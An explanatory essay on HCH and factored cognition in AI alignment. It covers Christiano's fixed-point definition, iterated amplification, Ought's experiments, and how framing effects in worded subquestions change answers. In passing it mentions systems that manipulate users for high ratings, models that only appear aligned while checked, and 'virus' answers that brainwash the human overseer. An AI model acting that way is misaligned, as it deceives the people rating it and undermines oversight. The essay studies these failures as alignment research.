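# How HCH and factored cognition depend on the human's instructions, the wording of questions and the time allowed

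## What HCH is and what it was meant to define

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a definition of what a person would think about a question after far more reflection than anyone has time for. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named it in 2016. In HCH, a person answers a question and can put subquestions to copies of themselves, who can put subquestions to further copies, and so on. The first person's answer is the HCH answer. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano wanted it to define the answers an AI system should learn to give when a question is too hard for any person to answer or check alone.

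Without such a target, designers tend to train on something they can measure. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a system that maximises the satisfaction its users report. Reported satisfaction is a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society until a capable system optimises it hard. The system may then score higher by keeping up fraudulent appearances or by manipulating users into giving high ratings. A definition of the judgment people would reach on reflection would give designers a better target.

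### Considered judgment

Christiano worked on the idea before he named it. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, published on Arbital (a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment), he supposes that he has a very powerful prediction algorithm and asks how to turn it into a machine that does what he wants. A function J that returned the right answer to any question would be enough, because the machine could compute J("What should the machine do?") and follow the answer. The difficulty is defining "right" without already having the answers.

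His proposal runs as follows. Someone hands him a question Q, and he spends a few days on it. He may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. He also has an oracle, to which he can put any other question Q′, and the oracle at once returns his considered judgment about Q′. That judgment is whatever he would have written down had he gone through exactly the same process starting from Q′. Write Rᴶ(Q) for the answer he gives to Q when J plays the part of the oracle. If J and Rᴶ agree on every question, then J reflects his considered judgment, and further reflection with its help leaves his views where they were. (Whether only one J has this property is a separate matter.)

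Chess shows how a circular definition can still determine answers. To decide whether White wins from some position, the human lists White's moves and asks the oracle, for each one, whether White wins once Black is to move. If any answer is yes, White wins. Each of those questions splits in the same way, and when a position is checkmate, the human reads the result off the board. If the answers for the final positions are correct, every answer that depends on them is correct too, even though the human never looks more than one move ahead. Christiano says that most questions do not divide so neatly, but he thinks being able to consider every intermediate question would help a lot, even with something as messy as how best to get to the moon.

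He also meant the definition to be usable. In his procedure, the predictor answers 99% of questions by forecasting what he would say. The other 1% of the time, he answers a training question himself, using the predictor as an oracle, and adds the result to the log the predictor learns from. If the predictor were perfect, its answers would be his considered judgment.

### The 2016 definition

The name HCH comes from a post of 29 January 2016, which Christiano later republished under his username on the forum LessWrong. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) introduces a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

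Christiano calls HCH the best way he currently knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", a phrase whose meaning is disputed, but says it has plenty of problems. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* he is more guarded, calling it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors. He hopes systems built on this pattern will reflect the human's enlightened judgment, at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". He also sees a tension between safety and capability, because a more cautious Hugh, who refuses to act on answers he cannot vouch for, makes the system safer but less capable. He leaves open whether a prudent person can have both safety and capability.

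In the comments, Richard Kennaway doubted that the construction gains anything. He argued that if Hugh asks the machine only about questions smaller than his own and does the rest himself, he gets the answer he would have reached unaided, only sooner. This is a weak objection to a definition, since the answer Hugh would reach after ten thousand years of work is the sort of thing one would like to define. But Kennaway also assumes that the two answers coincide, and they may not. Someone who thinks for ten thousand years remembers what he learned in the first thousand, while a copy of Hugh knows only what Hugh knew at the outset, plus whatever is in the question and in the answers it gets back. HCH is a good stand-in for long reflection only if that reflection can be divided into pieces small enough for a copy to handle with this limited knowledge.

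### Iterated amplification and its limit

Iterated amplification is a training scheme that puts this idea into practice. A person H trains an AI agent X. To answer a question, H puts a fixed number of useful subquestions to copies of X, one after another, and then writes an answer to the whole question. X learns, by supervised learning, to predict the answers that H gives with this help. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X learns from the resulting answers. As this repeats, H working with several copies of X stays slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to match it. In practice, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate H's part, which saves the human time.

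HCH is what this process would reach if X learned to imitate H-with-copies-of-X perfectly. Asking X would then be the same as asking H, who asks X, which is the same as asking H again, and unrolling this gives Hugh's tree. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, says that perfect imitation would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A real X falls short of this. It also does not contain the tree, because it learns only the answers and may reach them in a quite different way. Christiano draws the same distinction in the 2016 post, where he writes HCHᴾ for a predictor P's guess at what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He warns that this is not P's prediction of HCH, because the human inside HCHᴾ is reading P's guesses, including the mistaken ones.

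Because a trained model can differ from the ideal it is meant to imitate, Hubinger splits the safety of the scheme into two questions, which can have different answers. The first, which he calls outer alignment, is whether we would like a model that met its training objective exactly. For a scheme that trains X purely to imitate, this depends on whether HCH itself is safe. The second, inner alignment, is whether training produces a model that is really trying to meet that objective, rather than one that only appears to while people are checking.

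Hubinger sees reason to hope that HCH is safe because the tree consists entirely of humans and we can control what they do. But he also says that whether it is safe is likely to depend heavily on "the specific humans used" and the policy they follow. If HCH is safe because the people in the tree were told how to behave, an HCH with different people or instructions might not be.

The training scheme does not reduce this dependence. Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer. That standard is implicit in how the human picks subquestions and combines the replies, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts. In chess, a bad habit of H's would show up in lost games, but economic policy has no such score, so X would learn the habit.

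### Factored cognition and Ought

All of this assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues did not test that, because a hard-coded algorithm split the questions in their experiments instead of a human. The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned all five almost as fast as it did from the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. This is a good result for the training loop, but it doesn't show whether people can split hard questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

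Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into "many small and mostly independent tasks". In the setting relevant to HCH, each small task goes to someone who sees little or nothing of the rest. Ought, a non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, made factored cognition its main research question. It started with human participants because the language models of the day could not do the work.

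Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the notes to a talk from 2019, describes one such experiment. Participants acting as experts read a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. A judge who has never seen the article gets two conflicting answers and must decide whether the project could have worked. According to Stuhlmüller, one expert is instructed to be accurate and honest and the other to trick the judge. The judge asks subquestions, such as what the best argument for one answer is and how strong it is. Each subquestion goes to a new judge, who sees only the subquestion and two rival answers to it. The chain ends at a choice that requires no background knowledge, in this case between two quotations about a television programme whose makers built a small boat from the material but doubted that it would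 work at scale.

Ought calls this factored evaluation. It differs from HCH because the judges choose between answers instead of writing their own, as Hugh would, and because they are different people, not copies of one. When Stuhlmüller gave the talk, he had a working set-up after about six months of trying out designs, but he did not yet know which questions it could handle.

### A worked example

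The same talk contains an example small enough to follow all the way through. Hugh wears glasses and wonders, "Should I get laser eye surgery?" Ought uses the question to show how a judge might choose between two experts. As a case of HCH, Hugh splits it into three subquestions and sends each to a copy of himself:

1. What factors should I consider in choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses?
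2. How do the two options compare on those factors?
3. Given those comparisons, what should I decide?

The copy with the first subquestion asks two more copies for help. One looks up which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, and the other looks up which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions. Both can answer by reading, so this branch of the tree ends there. The first copy merges the two reports and returns a list: appearance, cost, effectiveness, and risk of complications.

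Hugh has to write that list into the second subquestion, because the copy who receives it hasn't seen the first copy's work and wouldn't know what "those factors" meant. This copy sends one question per factor to four more copies and combines their replies into a comparison. Hugh includes the comparison with the third subquestion, and the third copy answers that he should have the surgery, because over ten years the avoided costs and saved time will make up for its price. Hugh reads the three replies, finds nothing wrong and answers yes. Nine copies have worked on the question, and nobody, including Hugh, has seen all of the work.

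Most of the nine copies dealt with facts, but the third weighed a risk of complications against money and time. Another person given the same comparison might well have said no, judging that the risk outweighs the benefits. In HCH, the copy weighs them as Hugh would because he already has Hugh's preferences, so nobody has to describe them. If Hugh had sent the third subquestion to a stranger, as in Ought's experiments, he would have had to include his preferences in the message.

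### What Christiano holds fixed

A target for AI training should be well defined because training pushes a system towards a particular answer, and if the target allows several, the system will end up with one of them by accident. People also have to specify which version of HCH they mean before they can settle whether it is safe, which is the first half of Hubinger's split.

Christiano saw early that his definition had to hold the person and their environment fixed. He writes on Arbital that the outcome of his few days' work depends on the question and on the oracle, then adds in brackets: "It also depends on me and my environment, but let's hold those fixed." Each time he speaks of deciding something, he explains, he means the same two days unfolding again with a different question and a different oracle. A definition can properly do this, but somebody still has to choose what to hold fixed,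 and the environment was hard to specify even in his own training procedure. In its first version the training questions were random strings. He wondered what a person would do if they flipped 100,000 coins and found that the results spelled out a sensible question about scientific method. That person might rightly suspect that something odd was going on, and Christiano thought their behaviour from then on would be hard to predict and essentially impossible to test. He changed the procedure so that the training questions would resemble the ones that really come up.

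"Me and my environment" covers several settings, including the person, the instructions and training they have had, and the time allowed. Christiano grants that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. Hubinger notes that the scheme need not work for an arbitrary untrained human, only for the sort from whom one would actually collect data. Christiano gave himself a few days to think, while the 2016 post describes HCH as easy to specify very precisely but doesn't specify how long Hugh gets. In a comment under the post by paulfchristiano, Rafael Harth accordingly treated HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the human h and the time t that each human has to think.

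Harth's pair does not specify what form messages may take. In the account of considered judgment, questions and answers are computer files of up to a gigabyte each. Hugh and his machine exchange a question and an answer of no stated length. A later version of HCH lets the copies continue the conversation after that.

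## When the definition picks out a single answer

People who complain that HCH has no definite answer can mean three things. They may mean that HCH is not unique, because both "yes" and "no" to laser eye surgery satisfy the definition even when Hugh, his instructions, his time and the form of his messages are all fixed. They may mean that it is underspecified, because Hugh reaches a definite yes with an hour per question and a definite no with a week, and the definition doesn't specify how long he gets. Or they may mean that it is arbitrary, because nobody has a good reason to prefer the hour to the week.

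These complaints need different remedies. Mathematics can settle whether a solution is unique. Underspecification goes away as soon as someone writes the settings down, even if they choose them badly. Arbitrariness is harder to fix because it requires an argument about what the answers are for, which is part of the dispute over whether HCH is a suitable target at all.

### HCH as an equation

Write R(J) for Christiano's Rᴶ, the answers Hugh gives when the function J is his oracle. HCH is then a J that satisfies

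J = R(J).

Such a J is a fixed point of R. Hubinger calls HCH "the" fixed point, which assumes exactly one exists, but an equation can have no solutions, one, or many.

Christiano notes on Arbital that this one always has at least one solution if J may answer at random, and he cites Brouwer's fixed point theorem. Because Christiano caps the size of the files, there are finitely many possible questions and answers. For each question, a randomised J has a probability for every possible answer, and these add up to one, so a finite list of numbers describes J completely. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded, and it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. R turns each list into a list in the same set. Hugh can consult the oracle only so many times in a few days, so the chance that he writes a particular answer is a polynomial in J's probabilities. R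 is therefore continuous, meaning that a small change in J makes only a small change in R(J). Brouwer proved that a continuous map from a set of this kind to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is a solution.

The theorem sets no upper limit on the number of solutions. Suppose Hugh gets a yes-or-no question and always puts the same question to the oracle, which answers yes with probability p. If his rule is "repeat what the oracle says", he also answers yes with probability p. The equation is then p = p, and every p from 0 to 1 solves it. If his rule is "say the opposite", the equation is p = 1 − p, and the only solution is a coin flip, p = ½. The second rule would have no solution without randomness, which is why the theorem requires randomness.

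More sensible rules than these two have the same problem. *A survey of max-type recursive distributional equations* (Aldous and Bandyopadhyay, 2005) studies equations in which a random quantity has the same distribution as some function of independent copies of itself. In one example, each person in an endless tree adopts the majority opinion of the three people below them, with a small chance of adopting the opposite. In HCH, this would mean that Hugh asks three copies the question he was given, goes with the majority and occasionally gives the opposite answer by mistake. If he makes this mistake 5% of the time, the equation has three solutions: he answers yes about 94% of the time, about 6% of the time, or exactly half the time. The solutions are the same whatever the question is about, because no copy ever investigates it.

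Iterated amplification roughly amounts to starting with some model and applying R repeatedly, which may not lead to the right solution. With the majority rule, a first model that answers yes 51% of the time leads to the 94% solution within about twenty rounds, while one that answers yes 49% of the time leads to the 6% solution. With "say the opposite", a model that starts at 90% goes to 10%, then back to 90%, and never reaches the only solution.

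### Strange solutions

In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it wrote that HCH is a fixed point of a certain process, but that the process probably has many fixed points, some of which might be weird. For example, HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human reading it into returning the same answer. Or it might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. The second case is another version of "repeat what the oracle says", in which the human doesn't check the answer because the proof supposedly can't be communicated. Since nobody will simulate a vast number of people, cousin_it asked whether an approximation would lead to the right fixed point.

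Christiano agreed that HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H" if the queries are not well-founded. He added that if there is a bad solution, one has to work to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

Christiano had himself described a bad solution on Arbital. Suppose his considered judgment about every question is a virus V, an answer that makes him respond with V to whatever question he is considering. Then J reflects his considered judgment perfectly but is useless. Christiano thinks this extreme case is unlikely, because he can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't respond to them with a complicated virus, and because it isn't clear that any text could have that effect on him. But he finds unexpected answers with surprising effects more plausible when questions depend on each other in circles, and such effects could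 spread through related questions without being copied perfectly.

Christiano's first defence is to ask the oracle, before relying on an answer, whether looking at it would lead him into a mistake. He is optimistic that enough of this scrutiny would catch every plausible failure. It would not catch V in its pure form, however, because the oracle would also answer the safety question with V. If scrutiny fails, he would fall back on well-founded sets of questions.

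### Questions that bottom out

A set of questions is well-founded if every chain of subquestions ends, whatever answers come back. A question has rank 0 if Hugh answers it without consulting anyone. Otherwise, its rank is one more than the highest rank among the subquestions he might ask. If the set is well-founded, we can prove by induction on rank that HCH has only one solution.

Suppose J and K are both solutions. They agree on questions of rank 0, because Hugh answers those without the oracle. Now suppose they agree on every question below rank n, and Hugh is asked a question of rank n. His first subquestion doesn't depend on which oracle he has, since he hasn't received any replies yet. That subquestion has a lower rank, so J and K give each possible reply with the same probability. The same reasoning applies to each later subquestion and then to his final answer. So R(J) and R(K) agree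 at rank n, and because J = R(J) and K = R(K), J and K agree there too. By induction, they agree on every question.

This rules out V, provided that no copy would write it unprompted. A copy at the bottom of the tree consults nobody, so V can't reach him, and if he doesn't write it himself, nobody above him reads it either. But a unique answer can still be bad. If a copy at the bottom makes an honest mistake, or comes up with something persuasive but false, the single solution includes whatever the copies above him write in response.

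Keeping questions well-founded takes care. A chess game can return to an earlier position, and Christiano warns that a player who overlooks this may create a cycle. The cycle could take any value, although the correct result is a draw. Numbering the moves in each question and declaring a draw at some limit would fix that. For questions in general, Vaniver suggested in a comment to paulfchristiano that Hugh could pass along a count of how often he has split the problem, or the whole chain of questions so far. A copy could then notice that A depends on B, B on C, and C on A, and report that he didn't know how to make progress.

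A ban on circular questions also has a cost, because Christiano saw a use for them. Suppose Hugh wants the best design for a moon rocket. He searches for one, then asks the oracle "What is the best design?", which is the question he started with, and takes whichever of the two designs is better. Let ε be his chance of finding the best design by his own search, and q the chance that the oracle returns it. Then

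q = ε + (1 − ε)q,

and the only solution is q = 1, even if ε is one in a billion. Circularity here gives Hugh a perfect search almost for free. Unfortunately, "best" can only mean best by Hugh's own comparison, so if some unsound design would persuade him more than any sound one, the equation selects the unsound design with the same certainty. Christiano calls the approach dangerous, and he recommends well-founded questions as a way to avoid "the implicit optimization power of a fixed point computation".

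The ban may not hold in training. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the limit of training by imitation in theory has only one fixed point if the humans make every subquestion a strict reduction of the original, with no loops and no endless deferral. In practice, training goes only to a finite depth and people may not always manage a strict reduction, so several fixed points could be possible. The one that training reaches would then seem to depend on how the early models make their predictions. Hubinger and colleagues worry about models that take account of their own influence on the result. Their example, from outside HCH, is a model whose prediction of a falling stock market causes a sell-off that makes the prediction true.

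They also make a reassuring argument that a model predicting where amplification will end up should do no worse than amplification itself, since people were going to get that result anyway. The argument is good when there is one solution, but when there are several, an early prediction can change where the process ends, as they acknowledge. In the majority example, a lean of one percentage point was enough to do this.

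### Few enough consultations

HCH can also have a unique solution when a chain of questions leads back to an earlier one, as long as Hugh consults rarely enough. Suppose that on every question, and with any oracle, he makes at most c consultations on average, where c is less than one. This means he sometimes asks nothing.

Let J and K again be two solutions. For any one question, draw an answer from J and an answer from K, and correlate the draws so that they match as often as possible. Some chance of a mismatch may remain. Let d be the largest such chance over all questions. Now run Hugh twice on the same question, once with J and once with K, with the same passing thoughts in both runs and the oracles' replies correlated in this way. The two runs stay identical until the oracles first reply differently. Each consultation has a chance of at most d of being that moment, and Hugh makes at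 most c of them on average, so the chance that the runs end in different answers is at most c × d. In other words,

gap between R(J) and R(K) ≤ c × gap between J and K.

Since J and K are solutions, both gaps equal d, and the inequality becomes d ≤ c × d. Because c is below one, d must be zero, so J and K are the same. Probabilists call this a coupling argument.

The inequality also helps training converge. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay state Banach's general principle that a map which shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the map repeatedly leads there from any start. If c is 0.8 and each model imitates perfectly, twenty rounds bring any first model to within about 1% of HCH. They also show that an average of exactly one consultation is enough for a single answer in a simpler setting, where everyone draws their number of consultations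 from the same distribution regardless of the replies. The number must not always be one, and the tree is then certain to die out. "Repeat what the oracle says" falls under the exception because Hugh consults exactly once every time.

HCH would not be much use under this condition, however. If c is below one, each generation of copies is on average at most c times as large as the one before, so the whole tree contains at most 1/(1 − c) people on average, which is ten people for c = 0.9. The laser surgery tree had ten people, counting Hugh, but it still fails the condition because the limit applies to each question separately and the top question took three consultations.

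More ambitious trees are far from meeting this condition. In another comment to paulfchristiano, cousin_it proposed ten levels of people who each think for a day and send ten queries to the next level, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of work. Christiano guessed that, depending on the human, this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies can pass on data by a label without opening it. The tree still has a unique answer because it has a bottom level. With ten consultations per person, the coupling inequality would allow a difference to grow tenfold at every level. Whether real differences grow that much depends on how people combine the answers they get.

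### Budgets

A designer can force the chains to end instead of trusting Hugh to split every question properly. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a scheme that allows at most n calls to the human for the whole task, with HCH as the limiting case in which n is unbounded. Each question has a budget. A worker who asks a subquestion specifies how much of her budget it may use, and when the answer returns, her budget falls by the amount used. Every call uses some of the budget, so budgets shrink along every chain, and a chain must end when its budget runs out. Each question is now in effect "Q with n calls left", and questions of that form are well-founded even if Q itself never changes.

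A fixed budget of calls gives each of the toy rules exactly one answer. Under "repeat what the oracle says", Hugh with five calls left asks a copy with four, and so on down to a copy with none, who has to answer with his own hunch. The copies pass this hunch back up the chain, and it is the unique answer. Under "say the opposite", if the last copy's hunch is yes, the answer is yes for every even budget and no for every odd one. The answer keeps alternating as the budget grows, so the limiting case does not exist for this Hugh. When only the budget ends a chain, the definition has to specify the budget's size.

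Ought tried time budgets with real people in Mosaic, its web app for experiments on splitting questions. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) explains that work on a question uses up its budget, and that a participant who creates a subquestion can pass some of the budget to it. Participants had not yet settled on norms for using budgets, such as whether to use all the time available or return what they couldn't use well. In one-hour sessions they solved only a few of the problems they attempted, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. A budget guarantees that the work will stop, but how far people get depends on how much time they have and how they use it.

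### A family of definitions

All of this assumes a particular Hugh, and a different Hugh gives a different R and so a different equation to solve. Each choice of Rafael Harth's two parameters, the human h and the time t, therefore has its own equation. In his comment to paulfchristiano, t counts only the time a person spends thinking, not the time a subtree spends working. He thought it was unclear whether there is any human for whom an hour would be enough to give superintelligent answers.

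Two indices are too few because the answer can also depend on Hugh's instructions and the form of messages. Hugh will split the surgery question differently if his instructions are to list the relevant factors than if they are to look for the strongest argument on each side. Mosaic could limit how many characters went into and out of each question, and a copy who can receive only a few hundred characters can't compare the same evidence as one who receives a whole clinical trial behind a label. So the family needs at least four indices, HCH(h, i, t, m), where i stands for instructions and training and m for the form of messages. A version with a budget needs a fifth.

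If the questions are well-founded, each member of this family has exactly one solution. Two members can still give Hugh opposite advice about his eyes, and a fixed-point theorem can't determine which one to ask. How serious this is depends on how much the answers change when a setting changes, which can be learned only by observing how people answer questions.

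## How the wording of a subquestion changes the answer

HCH has one answer for each text that Hugh might receive, so the same question can get different answers when it is worded differently. For example, "What share of patients are satisfied?" and "What share of patients are dissatisfied?" are different texts about the same fact. The equation J = R(J) doesn't make their answers consistent unless Hugh treats the two texts alike. Psychologists have tested many times whether people treat equivalent wordings alike.

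### What a copy has to go on

When a friend asks Hugh an odd question, he can think back over the conversation or ask why the friend wants to know. But a copy of Hugh in the tree can't see the larger question that his own came from. Ought wants each worker to return whatever would most help the person who asked, and the worker has to infer what that is from the text of the question. In weak HCH, where each copy receives one question and returns one answer, a copy can't send a message back to check.

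In HCH, an outsider words only the top question, and Hugh and his copies word all the others. In a psychology experiment, by contrast, a researcher prepares two wordings and decides who gets which. If Hugh tends to ask about dangers, his copies do too, at every level of the tree. A copy is also less likely than a stranger to notice that a question is loaded, because he would have phrased it the same way.

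In the laser surgery tree, to use invented figures, 950 of 1,000 patients say a year later that they are satisfied and 50 say that they are not. Eighty have dry eyes or see glare at night, though most of them are satisfied anyway. If Hugh asks what share of patients are satisfied, the answer is 95%. If he asks what share the surgery harmed, the answer might be 8%, or much less if the copy counts only lasting damage to sight. These are different facts and may reasonably lead to different decisions, so Hugh can avoid the problem by asking for both. Changing "95% satisfied" to "5% dissatisfied" doesn't change the facts and shouldn't change the decision, but with people it often does.

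### How large the effects are

The best-known evidence is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Two groups of people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes were the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group chose the programme with the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second group. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently.

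Each person saw only one version, so we don't know how any of them would have answered the other version. But if the versions were assigned at random, a gap of 50 points means that at least about half of the people would have chosen differently under the other wording. For a Hugh picked at random from that population, there is at least a 50% chance that his answer depends on the wording.

Larger experiments have found a smaller effect. In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem as part of a project with 36 samples and 6,344 people. They measured effects in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They put the original effect at 1.13 and their own at 0.60, which is a gap of a little under 30 percentage points if about half of all participants chose the certain programme. The effect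 was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and never significantly reversed. It was about as large in the United States as elsewhere, and in laboratories as online, so recruiting Hugh from a different university would probably not get rid of it. (Language models may be susceptible too, and Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, compare them with people.)

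Changing a single verb can change the answer. In a survey experiment that Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them, although refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it. Klein and colleagues also repeated this experiment and report a much larger effect, with a d of 1.96 against Rugg's 0.65. That implies a gap of at least 65 percentage points, which is hard to believe of one verb, so Rugg's 16 points are probably the safer guide. Hugh faces the same kind of choice when he decides whether to ask "Should I go ahead with the surgery?" or "Should I rule the surgery out?"

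Numbers in a question also affect the answer. In the same project, people who first saw a figure that was clearly too high or too low gave estimates closer to that figure. The effect size ranged from 1.17 for the distance between San Francisco and New York to 2.42 for the number of babies born in the United States each day. If Hugh mentions that a friend put the risk of complications at 20%, a copy who has to guess the risk will probably guess higher.

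The disease problem doesn't always produce a clear gap. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a version about Covid policy that 1,000 Americans answered in autumn 2020. The gap was about 5 points and not statistically significant. This was unusual, since most of 11 other estimates from that year were at least as large as Klein and colleagues' average. Gaines had also changed the wording of the "saved" version by repeating the figure of 600, which incidentally made it clearer that the two options save the same number of people on average. He doubts that this explains the result, because the answers to the "deaths" version differed most from the original ones.

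### Whether knowledge or reflection protects people

If ignorance or haste caused these effects, a designer could reduce them by choosing an informed and careful Hugh. Knowledge does help in at least one case. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, asked students to imagine recruiting basketball players. Some read that a player had made 40% of his shots, and others that he had missed 60%. On a ten-point scale, the first group rated him 4.93 on average and the second 3.42. In another experiment, the wording had a smaller effect on people who knew a lot about basketball. Leong and colleagues attribute this to such people knowing how often players usually score, so that they have less need to guess from the wording whether 40% is good.

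Broader expertise gives less protection against framing. Gaines repeats Kahneman's account of Tversky giving the disease problem to public-health officials. They showed the framing effect too, and responded with "embarrassed silence" when he pointed out the inconsistency.

Personal experience may not help either. In Gaines's own survey, the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of Covid and about 6 points among those who didn't. He had expected the opposite, but the first group was too small for its gap to be statistically significant.

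Being reflective may not protect people from the effects of wording. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people read a report on school mathematics that said either that girls did as well as boys or that boys did as well as girls. Both versions describe equal results, but the group named second sounds like the standard for the first. Readers then had to say which sex was naturally better at mathematics, and they tended to choose the group named second. Two standard measures of reflective thinking did not predict who would do this, but people who were better at working out a writer's beliefs from the choice of sentence were more likely to do it. A more perceptive Hugh could therefore be more sensitive to wording.

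McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames. Arguments for and against treating the frames alike had little effect on the participants' views.

### When the wording is evidence

The participants may have a point, because a framing effect is a reasoning error only if both wordings give the reader the same information. There are two ways they might not.

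One explanation, from the psychologist David Mandel, is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap fell from 32 points to 16, although the fall was not statistically significant. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per condition, compared with Mandel's 38 or so, and found a strong effect even with the added word. A colleague of theirs who uses "exactly" in his teaching found 63% against 25% among 250 students. This ambiguity therefore seems to explain little of the effect, though Hugh should still write "exactly" when he means it.

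The other possibility is that the choice of words is itself evidence. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing effects and rationality* that a reader of "5% dissatisfied" learns both the figure and that someone chose to express it that way. Two descriptions can therefore be logically equivalent without being what they call information equivalent, which would require that the reader learn nothing relevant from the choice between them.

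In one of their experiments, people rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had a die with five white sides and one black. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of the people whose die had one black side gave the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tend to mention what has turned up more often than expected, so a reader who sees "5% dissatisfied" can reasonably suspect that 5% is high for this sort of operation.

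In another experiment, participants chose how to describe the disease problem to a committee. They saw the full facts, said which programme they preferred, and then filled in the wording. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If half of all writers prefer the certain programme, then by Bayes' rule a reader who sees "saved" should think there is about a 63% chance that the writer prefers it.

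0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48) ≈ 63%

as the chance that the writer prefers it. For a reader who sees "die", the chance is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52), or about 27%. It would be odd to ignore evidence like that. Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary, though, and say they don't know whether such leaks matter much in the usual form of the disease problem. Their case is stronger for single figures, like the share of patients satisfied.

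For single figures, Leong and colleagues tested whether the reader's guess about what is normal is enough to produce the effect. Some of their students read that the basketball player had made 40% of his shots or missed 60%, and then estimated the percentage a typical player makes. The average estimate was 42% among those who read "made" and 49% among those who read "missed". Each estimate went to another student, who read both the made and missed figures before rating the player. The average rating was 5.50 when the estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed". The second group of students never saw the one-sided wording, but it still affected their ratings. Hugh would be in the same position if he worded a question carefully but included a number from a copy who had answered a slanted question.

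The defence works less well when the asker and the answerer are copies of one person. A copy reads Hugh's wording better than a stranger would, because he knows how he writes when he is worried. Suppose Hugh has read an alarming report that leaves him favouring glasses over surgery at odds of 2 to 1, and he asks, "Should I really risk the surgery?" The copy, who has no evidence of his own, infers from the wording that something has alarmed Hugh and answers "glasses, 2 to 1". His caution is sensible, but if Hugh treats the answer as independent advice, he will multiply the two odds and arrive at 4 to 1, counting the same report twice.

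Sometimes Hugh's choice of word implies nothing. He may write "harm" only because that word was in the summary he had just read. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people to test whether listeners consider why a speaker chose a particular wording. The framing effect consistently shrank when speaker and listener were competing, but only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the frame. Copies of Hugh are on the same side, so they lack the competitive motive that reliably made listeners suspicious, and they may well read meaning into words that Hugh used by accident.

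The difficulty is more serious if Hugh has no settled preference. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a rational person's values may not be precise enough to rank two options. Suppose Hugh thinks that avoiding one point of risk is worth somewhere between two and three points of convenience. If the surgery adds one point of risk and one of convenience, he should keep his glasses, and if it adds one of risk and four of convenience, he should have the surgery. If it adds one of risk and two and a half of convenience, his values don't rank the two options. He might then say yes after reading "95% satisfied" and no after reading "5% dissatisfied", and neither answer would be a mistake. This defends Hugh's rationality well, but it doesn't help HCH. Better wording can't reveal a preference Hugh doesn't have, so HCH's answer will depend on how somebody phrased the question.

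### What Hugh can do about it

Hugh could ask every subquestion in several wordings and compare the answers. This takes many more copies. The surgery tree needed nine, and it would need thirty with two wordings for each subquestion at both levels. But it is a good way to detect problems with the wording. If the answers agree, Hugh can be fairly confident that it didn't matter which of the wordings he thought of was used.

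If the answers disagree, Hugh, like Tversky's officials, knows they are inconsistent but has no way to resolve the inconsistency. He can ask another copy, "One answer was yes and the other was no, so which should I trust?", but he has to word that question too, and the order in which he lists the answers can matter. Klein and colleagues found that people were more willing to admit reporters from a hostile country if they had first answered whether that country should admit reporters from their own (d = 0.30). Averaging the answers doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how many wordings of each sort Hugh wrote.

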